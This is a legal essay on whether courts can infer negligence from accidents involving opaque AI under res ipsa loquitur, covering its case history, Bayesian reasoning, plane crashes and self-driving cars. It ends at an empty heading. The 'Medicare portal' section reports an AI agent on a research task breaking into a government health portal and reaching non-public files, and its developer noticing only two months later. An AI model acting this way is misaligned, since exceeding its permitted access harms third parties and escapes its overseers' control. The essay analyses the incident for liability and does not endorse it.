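# Res ipsa loquitur and harms from opaque AI

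## The doctrine: its origin, its conditions and its effect in court

Res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", is a common-law rule that lets a court infer carelessness from the kind of accident. It is part of the law of negligence, the civil wrong of harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. Lawyers use it when a victim can show what injured them but not what anyone did wrong. Standard examples are a surgeon leaving a swab inside a patient and two trains of the same railway company colliding.

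Res ipsa loquitur is about 160 years old, and legal scholars now propose applying it to accidents involving AI systems whose inner workings nobody can read. For example, Casey (2019) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that a court can infer fault in a robot's crash without finding the faulty line of code. Whether such proposals work depends on when an AI failure is good evidence that someone was careless. Courts developed the criteria for judging this in cases about flour barrels, sugar bags and escalators.

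### What the claimant must prove

To win in negligence, the injured person who sues, called the claimant (or the plaintiff in American and older English cases), must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind the law compensates. The claimant must prove each point on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely true than not.

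An outsider tends to have trouble proving breach. The defendant and its employees know, or can find out, who tied the rope, when anyone last inspected the hoist and what the foreman told the new worker that morning. The person injured in the street can't. If the law required a witness who saw the knot slip, many careless defendants would win because nobody outside the building was looking.

So claimants fall back on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a court infers another fact. Kahn and Lopatka point out in *Res Ipsa Loquitur* (2020) that American judges routinely tell jurors they may rely on it as freely as on direct evidence. A res ipsa case is unusual because the accident itself is nearly all the evidence there is.

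### The flour barrel and the sugar bags

On 18 July 1863 Joseph Byrne, a Liverpool commission agent, was walking past the shop of Abel Boadle, a flour dealer, when a barrel of flour fell from an upper window onto his shoulder. Byrne could not work for two weeks, was lame for the rest of his life, and sued for £700. *The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb 2007) reconstructs the story from law reports and newspapers.

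Byrne had very little evidence. The law report of the Court of Exchequer's *Byrne v. Boadle* records four witnesses. One had not seen the barrel until it struck, and another saw it falling but did not know what made it fall. Byrne himself remembered nothing of the blow, and a surgeon described the injuries. None of them could say that Boadle's men had been lowering the barrel. The trial judge ruled that there was no evidence of negligence for a jury to consider and dismissed the claim, though the jury had first assessed damages at £50 in case an appeal succeeded.

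On appeal Boadle's barrister, Charles Russell, argued that nothing connected Boadle with the barrel, since a customer or a stranger might have been handling it. Even if Boadle's men had been handling it, he said, there was no evidence of carelessness "unless the occurrence is of itself evidence of negligence". Chief Baron Pollock, the presiding judge, replied that there were "certain cases of which it may be said res ipsa loquitur", and that this seemed to be one. Baron Bramwell added that the injured man had no means of knowing what went wrong, while the defendant, who did know, "does not think fit to tell the jury". Russell protested that a claimant could not use a defective case to force the defendant to explain himself.

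All four judges found for Byrne. Pollock reasoned that people who keep barrels in a warehouse have a duty to stop them rolling out, and that a barrel does not roll out without some negligence. He thought it would be "preposterous" to make the victim call the warehouse's own workers to prove that negligence. The barrel was in Boadle's custody, so its fall was prima facie evidence of negligence, enough for Byrne to win if Boadle did not rebut it. Boadle had to prove any innocent explanation. But Pollock agreed with Russell that many accidents do not support a conclusion of negligence.

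Both the Latin phrase and the idea were older than *Byrne*. Cicero had used the phrase, and it appears in an English usury case of about 1614. Courts had been presuming negligence against railways and stagecoaches for decades, and Webb notes that four of the six cases cited in *Byrne* concerned injured passengers. Passengers had a contract with the carrier, but the judges applied the same presumption for Byrne, who was a passer-by.

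The wording that lawyers still quote came two years later, in the Exchequer Chamber's *Scott v The London and St. Katherine Docks Company*. A customs officer was walking between warehouse doorways in the London docks when six bags of sugar fell on him. The trial judge directed a verdict for the dock company. On appeal, Chief Justice Erle announced the majority's rule that an accident is reasonable evidence of carelessness, "in the absence of explanation by the defendants", if the defendant or its servants managed the thing that caused it and such an accident "in the ordinary course of things does not happen" when managers take proper care. The officer got a new trial. All six judges agreed on the test, but Erle and one colleague dissented from the result because they could not find the necessary evidence in the trial judge's notes. The four-to-two split over whether falling sugar met the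 test shows how much it leaves to a judge's sense of what ordinarily happens.

### The three conditions

From Erle's sentence and later cases English lawyers draw three conditions:

1. The event is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence.
2. The thing that did the harm was under the defendant's control.
3. There is no evidence of how the accident actually came about.

Judges usually decide what "ordinarily" happens from common experience, sometimes with an expert's help. Inferring that someone was probably careless because an accident is rare when people are careful is a problem in probability, and it is easy to get wrong. The doctrine can apply even when the machinery is complicated. In the New Jersey case *Maureen McDaid v. Aztec West Condo*, the court allowed an inference of negligence when elevator doors struck someone, "however complex their operation may be", because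 everyone knows that elevator doors ordinarily should not do that.

The doctrine applies only when the cause of an accident is unknown, because it substitutes for missing facts. In *Barkway v South Wales Transport* (1950) a bus veered across the road because a tyre failed. Since this cause was known, the claimant had to prove that the bus company had been careless about the tyre.

Courts have had the most trouble with the condition of control, and two English railway cases show how fine their distinctions can be. In one, a passenger fell through a train door just after the train left the station, and could use the doctrine because the railway still had charge of the door. In the other, a small child fell out several miles down the line, and the doctrine did not apply because anyone on board might have opened the door by then.

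### The American wording and the quarrel over control

In the United States the usual reference point is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute publishes and that state courts may adopt. Section 328D of the second Restatement (1965) permits the inference when the event ordinarily does not occur without negligence, when the evidence sufficiently eliminates "other responsible causes, including the conduct of the plaintiff and third persons", and when the negligence falls within the defendant's duty to the claimant. The second condition replaces the earlier requirement of control by the defendant.

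Pennsylvania's Supreme Court adopted that section in *Gilbert v. Korvette's Inc* (1974), a case about a three-year-old whose foot caught at the bottom of a department-store escalator. Korvette's, the store, owned and ran the escalator, and Otis had built it and serviced it under contract. If the exclusive-control requirement were read strictly, neither company would have met it, so each could have blamed the other. Justice Roberts held that exclusive control is only one way of eliminating other causes, and that a jury may infer negligence against two defendants who share responsibility.

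Roberts relied on William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar of the time, who thought "control" was the wrong word. In his example, a rider's saddle slips off. The rider has exclusive control of the horse, but the natural inference is that whoever put the saddle on did it badly. Prosser wanted to drop the control requirement and ask only whether the defendant would be responsible for any negligence connected with the apparent cause. Many courts have reached much the same result by interpreting "control" broadly. The New York State Courts' *3.02 Res Ipsa Loquitor*, a guide for judges, explains that control at the time of the alleged carelessness can be enough, even if the defendant no longer had the thing when the accident happened.

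The third Restatement goes further. Under section 17, in the final text of 2010, a court may infer negligence when accidents of that type ordinarily result from carelessness by a certain class of people or firms, and the defendant is the "relevant member" of that class. Twerski (2009), in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, welcomed the drafting, having once written that whoever first spoke of exclusive control "should be shot at sunrise". For Twerski, the doctrine relies on a generalization that negligence is the best explanation for accidents of this kind. The weakness is that a generalization cannot show what this defendant did on the day. Pylman (2010), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, objects on this ground that section 17 is a bare statistical test without the old safeguards that tied a particular defendant to the injury. Prosser's saddle still seems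 a decisive answer to the literal control rule, but Pylman has a point that the test must somehow tie the defendant to the injury, and the phrase "relevant member" gives little indication of how.

### Inference, presumption and the defendant's answers

When the conditions are met, the doctrine in England and most American states yields a permissive inference, meaning the judge or jury may find negligence but need not, even if the defendant calls no evidence. In a few states, including California, it raises a rebuttable presumption, so the court must find negligence unless the defendant produces evidence against it. According to Justia's *CACI No. 417. Special Doctrines*, a page on California's standard jury instructions, the presumption drops away once the defendant offers evidence that could support a finding of no negligence. The jury then weighs the evidence, and the claimant still has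 to persuade it that the defendant was negligent.

Ariel Porat and Alex Stein call the Anglo-American version of the doctrine "soft" and contrast it with Israel's "hard" version. In Israel, once the conditions hold, the claim succeeds unless the defendant disproves negligence, so a defendant who leaves the judge undecided loses.

Otis got a new trial in *Gilbert* because of these differences. The trial judge had told the jury that the accident raised "a true rebuttable presumption" against Otis, but Roberts held that circumstantial evidence supports only a permissive inference unless it is too strong for any reasonable person to reject.

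Whether the doctrine should create a presumption or an inference depends on its purpose. Kahn and Lopatka argue that a presumption suits Bramwell's aim of forcing a knowledgeable defendant to talk, while an inference suits the aim of reaching accurate verdicts on the available evidence. Bramwell's aim matters less now that each side must disclose its evidence before trial. In Kahn and Lopatka's view, the better-reasoned decisions no longer require the defendant to know more than the claimant. If a car crashes on a deserted road and kills both driver and passenger, the passenger's estate can still use the doctrine against the driver's, even though neither side knows more than the other about the cause. This matters for AI because the maker may understand what caused the harm no better than the victim does.

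A defendant who does respond has several ways out. The English list comes from Lord Justice Brooke's judgment in *Ratcliffe v Plymouth and Torbay Health Authority* (1998), where a man had a spinal anaesthetic for ankle surgery and developed a serious neurological defect that nobody had expected. The defendant can:

- dispute the facts, so that they no longer speak for themselves;
- show that it did not have control;
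- offer a plausible explanation that involves no negligence;
- accept that nobody can explain the accident, but show that it took all reasonable care.

An innocent explanation has to be more than a theoretical or remote possibility, but how much more is disputed. Twerski gives the example of a plane that crashes during a storm severe enough to cause wind shear. The third Restatement's commentary treats the storm as an argument for the jury. Twerski argues that the judge should seriously consider ending the case at that point, because jurors have no rational way to weigh a generalization against hard evidence about the particular flight. The New Jersey Courts, in the notes to a standard jury charge, describe a much stricter standard, under which the defendant may win outright if its evidence leaves "no doubt" that the cause was innocent or outside its responsibility. Twerski's version looks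 too favorable to defendants, because a storm makes an innocent cause more likely but doesn't rule out pilot error.

### Is it a doctrine at all?

Many judges think that the doctrine is just common sense with a Latin name. Lord Shaw remarked in *Ballard v North British Railway* (1923) that nobody would have called the phrase a principle had it not been in Latin. In *Lloyde v West Midlands Gas Board* (1971), Lord Justice Megaw called it "an exotic phrase" for a common-sense approach. Lord Justice Hobhouse said in *Ratcliffe* that it is normally no longer useful once both sides have called their witnesses and experts. The Supreme Court of Canada acted on the criticism in *Fontaine v British Columbia* (1998), holding that the maxim should be treated "as expired". Canadian judges may still infer negligence from circumstantial evidence, but they do so without using the maxim.

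Kahn and Lopatka tested whether a res ipsa instruction affects jurors. They gave people three written cases, one favouring the claimant, one favouring the defendant and one close, and added the instruction to the standard jury instructions for half of the readers. In two of the three cases, readers who got the instruction sided with the claimant more often than the others, but the results were inconclusive. They found no evidence that the instruction reduced confusion, and concluded that it either biases jurors or has no effect.

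Yet courts that reject the phrase still reason the same way. In *Thomas v Curley* (2013), a patient came out of an uncomplicated gallbladder operation with a bile duct injury well away from where the surgeon had been working. The English Court of Appeal held that this called for an explanation of how it could have happened without negligence, but said the point had nothing to do with res ipsa loquitur. In *O'Connor v Pennine Acute Hospitals* (2015), which concerned an injury after a hysterectomy, the same court again disclaimed the doctrine but let the trial judge count the hospital's lack of a plausible explanation against it. These decisions are hard to distinguish from *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), an acknowledged res ipsa case, in which Lord Justice Denning imagined the patient saying that he went in with two stiff fingers, came out with four, and would like the hospital to explain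 that if it could. Where the doctrine yields only an inference, then, the disagreement is mostly about what to call it, but in California or Israel, where the doctrine does more, abolishing it would change who wins.

### What the doctrine leaves to the claimant

Res ipsa loquitur allows a court to infer carelessness from an accident, but the claimant must first show that the defendant's thing caused the injury. Byrne could show this because witnesses saw the barrel hit him, and the customs officer knew that sugar had knocked him down. A claimant may also prove the link with circumstantial evidence, but Pylman would withhold the doctrine from anyone who has not first implicated the particular defendant. With software, the link can be much harder to see. A patient who gets worse after a program misreads a scan must still show that the misreading, and not the disease, caused the decline.

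### What makes an AI system opaque

An AI system is opaque when nobody, including its makers, can trace its outputs to reasons a person can check. Machine learning tends to produce such systems. Developers give the system examples rather than rules, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs fit. A deep neural network uses those numbers to pass each new input through many layers of calculation. An engineer can inspect every number and still not learn why the network flagged one scan as cancer and not another, because the calculation does not break down into steps a person can interpret. Some tools estimate which features of an input counted most, but they mainly help developers and are of little use to a doctor or a judge. The system's history adds a second kind of obscurity, because one firm may gather the data, another train the model,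 and a hospital or carmaker use it, and a mistake at any of those stages can surface much later as the same unexplained error.

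## How an accident can be evidence of negligence

When nobody can see inside a system to find out what went wrong, a claimant has to argue from how often accidents like this happen to careful people and how often to careless ones. Courts condense this comparison into the doctrine's first condition, that the accident "ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence". Kaye (1979), in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, argued that judges use the phrase to make different claims, some of which don't support an inference of negligence.

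Two Oregon cases show the confusion. In *Brannon v. Wood* (1968), a man was left paralysed from the waist down after surgery to remove a tumour near his spine. The court refused to apply the doctrine, because the test is whether negligence is usually the reason when such an injury happens, not whether the injury is rare. Three years later, in *Dacus v. Miller*, a surgeon damaged a patient's facial nerve during an ear operation, and an expert testified that this would not ordinarily happen with due care. The same court thought this testimony was enough to support an inference of negligence, although the patient lost on a technical point. But the expert had said only that the injury is rare when surgeons take due care. If nearly all surgeons are careful, most of these rare injuries could still come from careful surgeons.

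### The formula

Kaye sorts this out with Bayes's theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For an accident it comes down to one line:

**odds of negligence after the accident = odds of negligence before it × likelihood ratio**

The odds before the accident come from the base rate, which is how common negligence is in that activity, whether or not anyone is injured. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the accident is with negligence than without it. The claimant needs the resulting odds of negligence to be better than even, which means a probability above 50%.

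Suppose surgeons are negligent in 1 operation in 100, and a certain injury follows 1 negligent operation in 1,000 but only 1 careful operation in 100,000. In 10 million operations, the 100,000 negligent ones produce 100 injuries and the 9.9 million careful ones produce 99. The probability that an injured patient's surgeon was negligent is therefore only about 50%, even though the likelihood ratio is 100.

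Now suppose the injury follows 1 careful operation in 20,000. Careful surgeons then cause 495 injuries while negligent surgeons still cause 100, so the probability of negligence falls to about 17%. In both cases an expert could truthfully tell the court that the injury hardly ever happens when surgeons take care.

Showing that negligence makes the accident more likely isn't enough either. In Kaye's example, 10% of surgeons are careless, and a dangerous operation injures 90% of their patients and 80% of other surgeons' patients. An injury raises the probability of negligence only from 10% to 11%. Kaye therefore wanted juries, in most cases that rest on such frequencies, to ask whether the accident is *much* more likely with negligence than without it.

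How much more likely the accident must be with negligence than without it depends partly on what the claimant could have found out. Kaye imagines a light plane that vanishes in fair weather. The passenger's widow suggests that the pilot took on too little fuel, but she doesn't call the airport worker who filled the tank. A jury may suspect that the worker's testimony would not have helped her. Suppose the probability of negligence is 50% before the accident, and claimants fail to find direct evidence three times as often against careful defendants as against negligent ones. The widow can then win only if the accident is more than three times as likely with negligence as without it. If nobody could have found such evidence, its absence means little. If the defendant knows more and stays silent, the inference of negligence gets stronger.

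Even a developer that cannot explain an opaque AI system's error can usually say how it tested the system and what the logs recorded. A claimant who has seen this evidence and still can't point to a lapse has a weaker case than if the developer had produced nothing.

### The same arithmetic for an AI system

Careful surgeons rarely cause disasters, but AI systems often make errors at a noticeable rate even when their builders were careful, so an error is much weaker evidence of negligence. Suppose a program for reading scans errs in 2% of cases if its builder was careless and 1% if its builder was careful. If 10 of 100 builders are careless and each builder's program reads 1,000 scans, the careless builders' programs make 200 errors and the others make 900. An error is then about 18% likely to come from a careless builder. If half the builders are careless, the figure is about 67%. The verdict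 therefore depends on the share of careless builders, which a court has no way to look up.

Even 67% may not be enough, because the carelessness must also have caused the injury. If careful work would have prevented only half of a careless builder's errors, the probability that carelessness caused this particular error is half of 67%, or about 33%. A small likelihood ratio therefore weakens the claimant's case on both carelessness and causation. The causation requirement hardly matters in the surgical example, since care would have prevented 99 out of every 100 injuries that followed negligent operations.

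A record of errors can be much better evidence than a single error. If a program got 20 scans wrong out of 1,000, and the errors were independent of each other, the likelihood ratio would be about 50. That would raise the probability that the builder was careless from a base rate of 10% to about 85%. The claimant would still have to prove causation.

### Why courts came to infer negligence from plane crashes

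Aviation is the best historical example of these numbers changing. In the 1930s, American courts tended to refuse to infer negligence from aircraft crashes. In *Haasman v. Pacific Alaska Air Express* (1951), an airliner had disappeared without a trace in normal weather on its way from Alaska to Seattle, and the court held that a jury could infer negligence. In 1961, a federal court in New York called the doctrine firmly accepted against airlines.

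Courts became readier to blame the airline as flying became safer. Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, explains this with compliance error, which is an inadvertent failure to take a precaution that has to be repeated. Drivers must keep looking for pedestrians, nurses must count sponges, and mechanics must inspect the same parts before every flight. Nobody does this perfectly. Grady quotes an estimate that drivers make one error every two miles but have a collision only once every 61,000 miles. Yet courts generally treat any such lapse as negligence if it causes an accident, even when the person's overall record is excellent.

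Equipment such as radar prevents many crashes that no crew could have avoided without it. It also gives the crew a screen to watch and the mechanics another device to check. Crashes become less likely when the crew is careful, which raises the likelihood ratio, and the extra tasks raise the base rate of lapses. Both changes favour the claimant. Grady contrasts *Haasman* with *Walston v. Lambertsen* (1965), in which a crab boat sank in good weather and the court refused the inference. The crew of a simple boat has fewer tasks to forget, and the boat can sink in more ways that are nobody's fault.

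Grady expected the trend to reverse eventually. Once a computer monitors the radar and sounds an alarm, it may prevent more human lapses than unavoidable accidents, which would make a crash weaker evidence of negligence again. The theory fits the decisions well, but Grady built it from reported cases and did not measure how often crews lapse. Courts also remained more reluctant to draw the inference for small private planes.

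AI seems to be at two points in this history at once. Errors in a model's answers look like crashes in early aviation, because careful developers can't yet prevent them all. But people also do repetitive work around the model, such as testing each new version, limiting what it can reach, reading its logs and installing fixes, and they sometimes forget. Grady also notes that courts almost always refuse the inference when an aircraft drops suddenly in clear-air turbulence, but allow it when an elevator drops, since a properly maintained elevator hardly ever does. A chatbot's wrong answer to a hard medical question is closer to the turbulence case, while an agent that can still make payments a month after someone should have cancelled its access is closer to the elevator case.

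### Failures that care cannot yet prevent

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that some AI failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. If so, careful and careless developers have these failures equally often. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so such an accident is not evidence of negligence.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that releasing a system that remains very dangerous can itself be careless. Courts already say this about drugs that are too harmful for anyone to take. Lord Reid made a similar point in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball struck a woman outside the ground. He said that people should not play cricket in a place where they can't do so without substantial risk to others. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had answered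 such a lawsuit by saying the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

This is a good answer to Weil, but it gives little help to a claimant whose only evidence is the accident. To show that the release was careless, the claimant needs evidence of what the developer knew or should have known about the danger, and of what it stood to gain by going ahead. Grady would call that specific negligence, the ordinary kind in which a claimant identifies what the defendant did wrong.

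Ramakrishnan proposes something close to res ipsa loquitur for the worst cases. If a model does something very like a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety that people are entitled to expect, the claimant should reach the jury without further evidence of breach. One example is a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan considers such a malfunction strong but not conclusive evidence that the developer was negligent.

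That may be right where developers can reliably prevent the behaviour. But a more shocking failure isn't necessarily stronger evidence of negligence. If the best available methods only halve the rate at which a model does something terrible, the likelihood ratio is 2, the same as for the ordinary errors in the scan example. The proposal is easier to defend as a way to make the developer produce its evidence than as a claim about what probably happened.

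Ramakrishnan is less worried than many scholars about opacity, because courts judge human mistakes without understanding the neuroscience behind them and can judge a developer by its policies, release decisions and accident rates. It is harder to prove that the developer's breach caused the injury. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a round of safety tests and the model later gives a user dangerous advice. The user must show that the tests would have changed something, perhaps by delaying the release or leading the developer to add a safeguard. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, and Ramakrishnan concedes that this worry is stronger than the general complaint about black boxes. In *Byrne*, whatever carelessness let the barrel fall also caused the injury, whereas a court can be sure that an AI developer was careless and still not know whether that carelessness contributed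 to the harm.

### Choosing the comparison and knowing the outcome

Every number in the formula depends on the comparison class, the group of cases used to calculate the frequency. Kaye suggests starting with the rate of malpractice among local surgeons, then adjusting for factors such as the surgeon's training and whether the operation came late in a shift. In another of Kaye's examples, a pilot's 3,000 hours of experience lower the probability of negligence before the crash. For an AI developer, the class might be all software companies, the handful of firms that build the most advanced models, or this firm's own earlier products. Moving the base rate from 10% to 50% raised the probability of negligence in the scan example from 18% to 67%, so each side has reason to argue for the class that favors it. A sensible restriction is to define the class by facts available before the accident.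 Otherwise a lawyer can keep adding details until the class contains only one case, which makes the frequency meaningless.

Some scholars would treat a model like an employee and hold its developer liable for the model's wrongs. Ramakrishnan lists "artificial negligence" and its "baseline problem" among the difficulties with this approach. Someone has to decide what to compare the model with, and its conduct may count as negligent compared with a careful human but not with the best rival program, or vice versa. For example, a program could make fewer mistakes than any doctor but still make one that no doctor would.

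For a new kind of harm, there may be no class of similar accidents to consult. Kaye accepts that without frequencies, a probability expresses how confident a reasonable person would be. Judges rely on that kind of confidence when they appeal to common experience of barrels and elevators. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of AI agents, and experts may have seen only a few incidents, so a juror's confidence may come mostly from comparing the agent with a person. That comparison can mislead, because when a burglar breaks into a house, people draw conclusions about the burglar rather than about whoever trained them.

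Hindsight bias makes this worse, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. After an accident, the one precaution that would have stopped it looks obvious, and jurors easily forget the thousands of other possible failures the developer had to consider. This can distort a verdict, for example by leading jurors to count the accident twice. In Kaye's formula, the base rate should exclude the accident, because the likelihood ratio already accounts for it. In the scan example, an error should raise a juror's estimate from 10% to 18%. A juror who starts at 18% because the error already makes the builder look bad, and then counts the error again, ends up at about 31%.

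### The Medicare portal

A recent incident involving an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, shows how hard the inference can be. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, it reached public and non-public files. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that officials said the agent was working on a health research task at the time. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been affected.

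Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on press reports and OpenAI's own account. On 18 June, the agent found a way to make the server run instructions it sent through a public reporting page, without a private account or password. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after another incident, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

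Suppose someone suffered a loss because of the intrusion and sued OpenAI for negligence. We know how the agent got in, but the public account leaves open why it did so and what OpenAI had done to prevent it. The accident in *Haasman*, by contrast, was wholly unexplained.

The best argument for inferring negligence is that OpenAI could have contained the agent. A research task does not require breaking into a government server, and OpenAI ran the agent, so it could decide which websites the agent could reach and which actions needed a person's approval. Neither precaution requires understanding the model's reasoning. OpenAI also took about two months to notice the intrusion, which suggests that nobody was watching closely enough, and watching is the sort of repetitive work in which Grady expects lapses. If OpenAI replied that no monitoring could have caught the agent, the claimant could ask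 why the agent had access to the open internet at all. The intrusion also resembles a human crime, so it seems to fit Ramakrishnan's proposal.

However, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents had carried out. If a careful company's agents do something like this once in 10 million tasks, and the company runs 50 million, it should expect about five such incidents, so a single one would not be evidence of carelessness. There is also no established record of what careful companies achieve with agents of this kind, and the precautions may look more obvious now than they did in June. The portal's operator may have been careless too, since its server accepted instructions from a stranger. Finally, the two-month delay in discovering the intrusion did not cause it unless someone watching in real time would have stopped the agent.

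The argument for inferring negligence is stronger, but only for containment. The intrusion is weak evidence of whether OpenAI trained the model carelessly, because nobody knows how often a carefully trained model would do the same. It is better evidence about the limits on the agent's access, since an agent that cannot send instructions to outside servers cannot break into one this way. A court could reasonably let a jury infer negligence if OpenAI offered no account of those limits. But if OpenAI showed that it had restricted and monitored the agent as carefully as anyone then knew how, the intrusion alone should not be enough. OpenAI's records of how many tasks the agents ran, what they could reach and which alarms went off would be much better evidence than the accident.

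## Self-driving vehicles and robots: inferring fault from the crash record

A self-driving car has to sense the road constantly, using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Its event data recorder keeps a detailed log of what the sensors detected and what the car did before a crash. Casey argues that investigators can usually infer fault from this log without reading the software.

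Many legal scholars had assumed the opposite, because nobody could hope to find one mistake among millions of lines of code. Casey replies that the code is like Boadle's warehouse. Byrne couldn't see what happened behind the upper window, but he didn't need to, because a barrel fell out of it. A court that can't interpret a car's neural network can still see that the car left its lane and hit someone. Like Ramakrishnan, Casey notes that courts judge people without understanding their brains. They judge drivers using traffic codes, road signs and what the driver did on the road.

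The comparison shows that a court can decide fault without examining the code, but not that a crash is good evidence of carelessness. A falling barrel is good evidence because careful warehouses almost never drop barrels on people. Whether a crash is too depends on a separate question, how often carefully built cars crash.

The logs can be very good evidence. In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, driving on the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, hit a truck that was turning across its path. The truck driver implied that Brown had been doing more than 85 miles per hour and said he had been watching a Harry Potter film. The car's data put the speed at 74, and investigators found no evidence of the film. The data also counted against Brown, because it showed that he had kept his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes in which the system required it.

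### The motorcyclist and the Cruise car

Casey's main example is a minor collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was travelling at 12 miles per hour in the middle of three lanes when it began to move left. Oscar Nilsson, riding a motorcycle between the lanes at about 17 miles per hour, moved up into the space it was leaving. A minivan ahead slowed, the gap on the left closed, and the Cruise car returned to the middle lane. It clipped Nilsson, who fell and hurt his shoulder and neck.

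The police blamed Nilsson for passing on the right when it was unsafe. He sued General Motors in January 2018, alleging that the car itself "drove in such a negligent manner" that it veered into him. Casey believes this was the first time anyone had accused a robot of negligence in an American court filing. The case settled quickly.

Nilsson's wording greatly affects what the log can prove. If a court asks whether the car drove as a careful driver would, the log is nearly all the evidence it needs. If it asks whether General Motors took reasonable care in building and testing the car, the log shows only the result of that work on one occasion. Michigan treats an automated driving system as the driver under its traffic laws, and a court that did the same in negligence could infer fault from bad driving alone. It would then have to decide whether to compare the car with a careful human or with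 a better car, which is the baseline problem Ramakrishnan describes.

The collision also shows that a detailed record doesn't always settle who was at fault. Cruise's report gave the speeds and positions, but the two sides still disagreed about who should have given way. Casey regards the police finding as straightforward and suspects that it encouraged the settlement. But Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the roles of the car and its human safety driver as "hotly contested".

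### Toyota and the inference of a product defect

The closest precedents are lawsuits against Toyota by people who said faulty software had made their cars accelerate suddenly. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million even though the claimants could not isolate the cause. Casey, citing the scholar David Vladeck, says the jury applied res ipsa loquitur. Toyota later settled more than 400 related cases.

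In a federal case in California, Toyota asked the judge to rule in its favour before trial because the claimant could not identify a precise software fault. It argued that the driver, Mrs St. John, must have pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The judge refused because Mrs St. John's testimony and the expert evidence would let a reasonable jury conclude that the car had kept accelerating while she braked.

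Casey treats the two cases as equivalent, but the California judge decided only that a jury could hear the claim. Besides the accident itself, the claimant there had her own account of the braking and a large body of expert evidence. The ruling supports Casey's claim that nobody has to find the faulty line of code, but it gives weaker support to the idea that inference spares claimants expensive disputes between experts.

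Claims against manufacturers often rest on a product defect, meaning a fault in a product's manufacture, design or warnings, and product liability law has its own form of the inference. Section 3 of the third Restatement's volume on products liability (1998) allows a court to infer a defect when two things are true:

- Accidents like this one usually happen because a product is defective.
- Causes other than a defect that existed when the product was sold were not solely responsible.

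The claimant doesn't have to name the part that failed. If a new car's steering locks on a straight road, a jury can infer that something was wrong with the car without knowing what. The requirement that the defect existed at the time of sale is awkward for software, because a manufacturer can introduce a fault in an update years later.

Product liability does not fully remove the problem of proving fault, though some scholars expected it to because lawyers often describe it as strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. Casey calls strict products liability a "zombie" that survives in the literature although courts have mostly abandoned it. Strict liability still applies to manufacturing defects, such as a bad sensor in one car. But for a design defect, most states ask whether the maker could reasonably have prevented the harm, which is close to a negligence test. Driving software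 usually raises a design question, since every car in the fleet runs the same program. Section 3 therefore helps a claimant who can't identify the defect, but the crash must still be a kind that defects usually cause.

### Casey's four kinds of accident

Casey sorts accidents by whether a robot collided with another robot or with something else, such as a pedestrian or an ordinary car, and by whether there is clear evidence of the cause:

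- **A robot and a non-robot, with clear evidence.** Investigators look first for carelessness by the human, and often stop there. If they find none, they infer that the robot was defective or its maker negligent.
- **Two robots, with clear evidence.** If one car runs into another that is waiting at a light, ordinary traffic rules identify the one at fault.
- **A robot and a non-robot, without clear evidence.** The claimant relies on res ipsa loquitur in its traditional form, provided that the claimant's own carelessness was not the sole cause.
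- **Two robots, without clear evidence.** Casey expects almost no accidents of this kind and would leave manufacturers and insurers to divide the cost.

Even where the evidence is clear, the reasoning about robots and non-robots is too quick, because ruling out a careless human does not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A tyre can burst on a well-maintained car, and a carefully tested system can still misread an unusual scene. Finding no human at fault makes a defect more likely, but how much more likely depends on how often careful manufacturers' cars crash in the same way.

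The doctrine is more useful when a person has been hurt and nobody outside the company knows why. Casey calls it an "information-forcing" rule in such cases. The claimant can reach a jury by showing that the robot caused the injury and that this kind of accident usually points to a defect or negligence. The manufacturer then has a strong reason to produce the log and its test results, because a jury that hears no explanation may find against it. Baron Bramwell also aimed to draw information from the defendant in *Byrne*.

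This has more force in some states than in others. Most states allow only a permissive inference, so a manufacturer with damaging records may prefer to stay silent and hope the jury doesn't infer negligence. Under a rebuttable presumption, a manufacturer that stayed silent would lose. Casey acknowledges the difference and suggests that a consistent rule may become more valuable as automated accidents increase.

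### The California reports

Casey cites crash reports from California as evidence that investigators can already assign fault in this way. Companies testing autonomous vehicles there must report any collision that causes injury or property damage, and they reported at least 120 accidents between 2014 and September 2018. The vehicle was in autonomous mode in 86 of them, and the automated system was at fault in two of those. Casey found no report that any had gone to trial.

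According to Casey, "authorities" resolved the question of blame in every case. But the figures come from reports the companies filed and a tally by the news site Axios, so the finding that the automated system was to blame in only two cases depends heavily on accounts written by potential defendants. Casey also notes that nobody formally decided any of these cases under res ipsa loquitur.

The companies may well have been right about most of the 86 accidents. Casey's examples include a human driver running into the back of a Cruise car that was waiting at a traffic light. But drivers who cause accidents seldom have a good claim, so the lack of trials doesn't tell us much about harder cases. Casey contrasts these accidents with roughly 30,000 that Californians contested in court in 2015, but those came from a far larger number of crashes. The reports show that logs make easy cases easier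 to resolve, but they are weak evidence that we can infer from a log whether a manufacturer was careless.

### When the record is complete, and when it is missing

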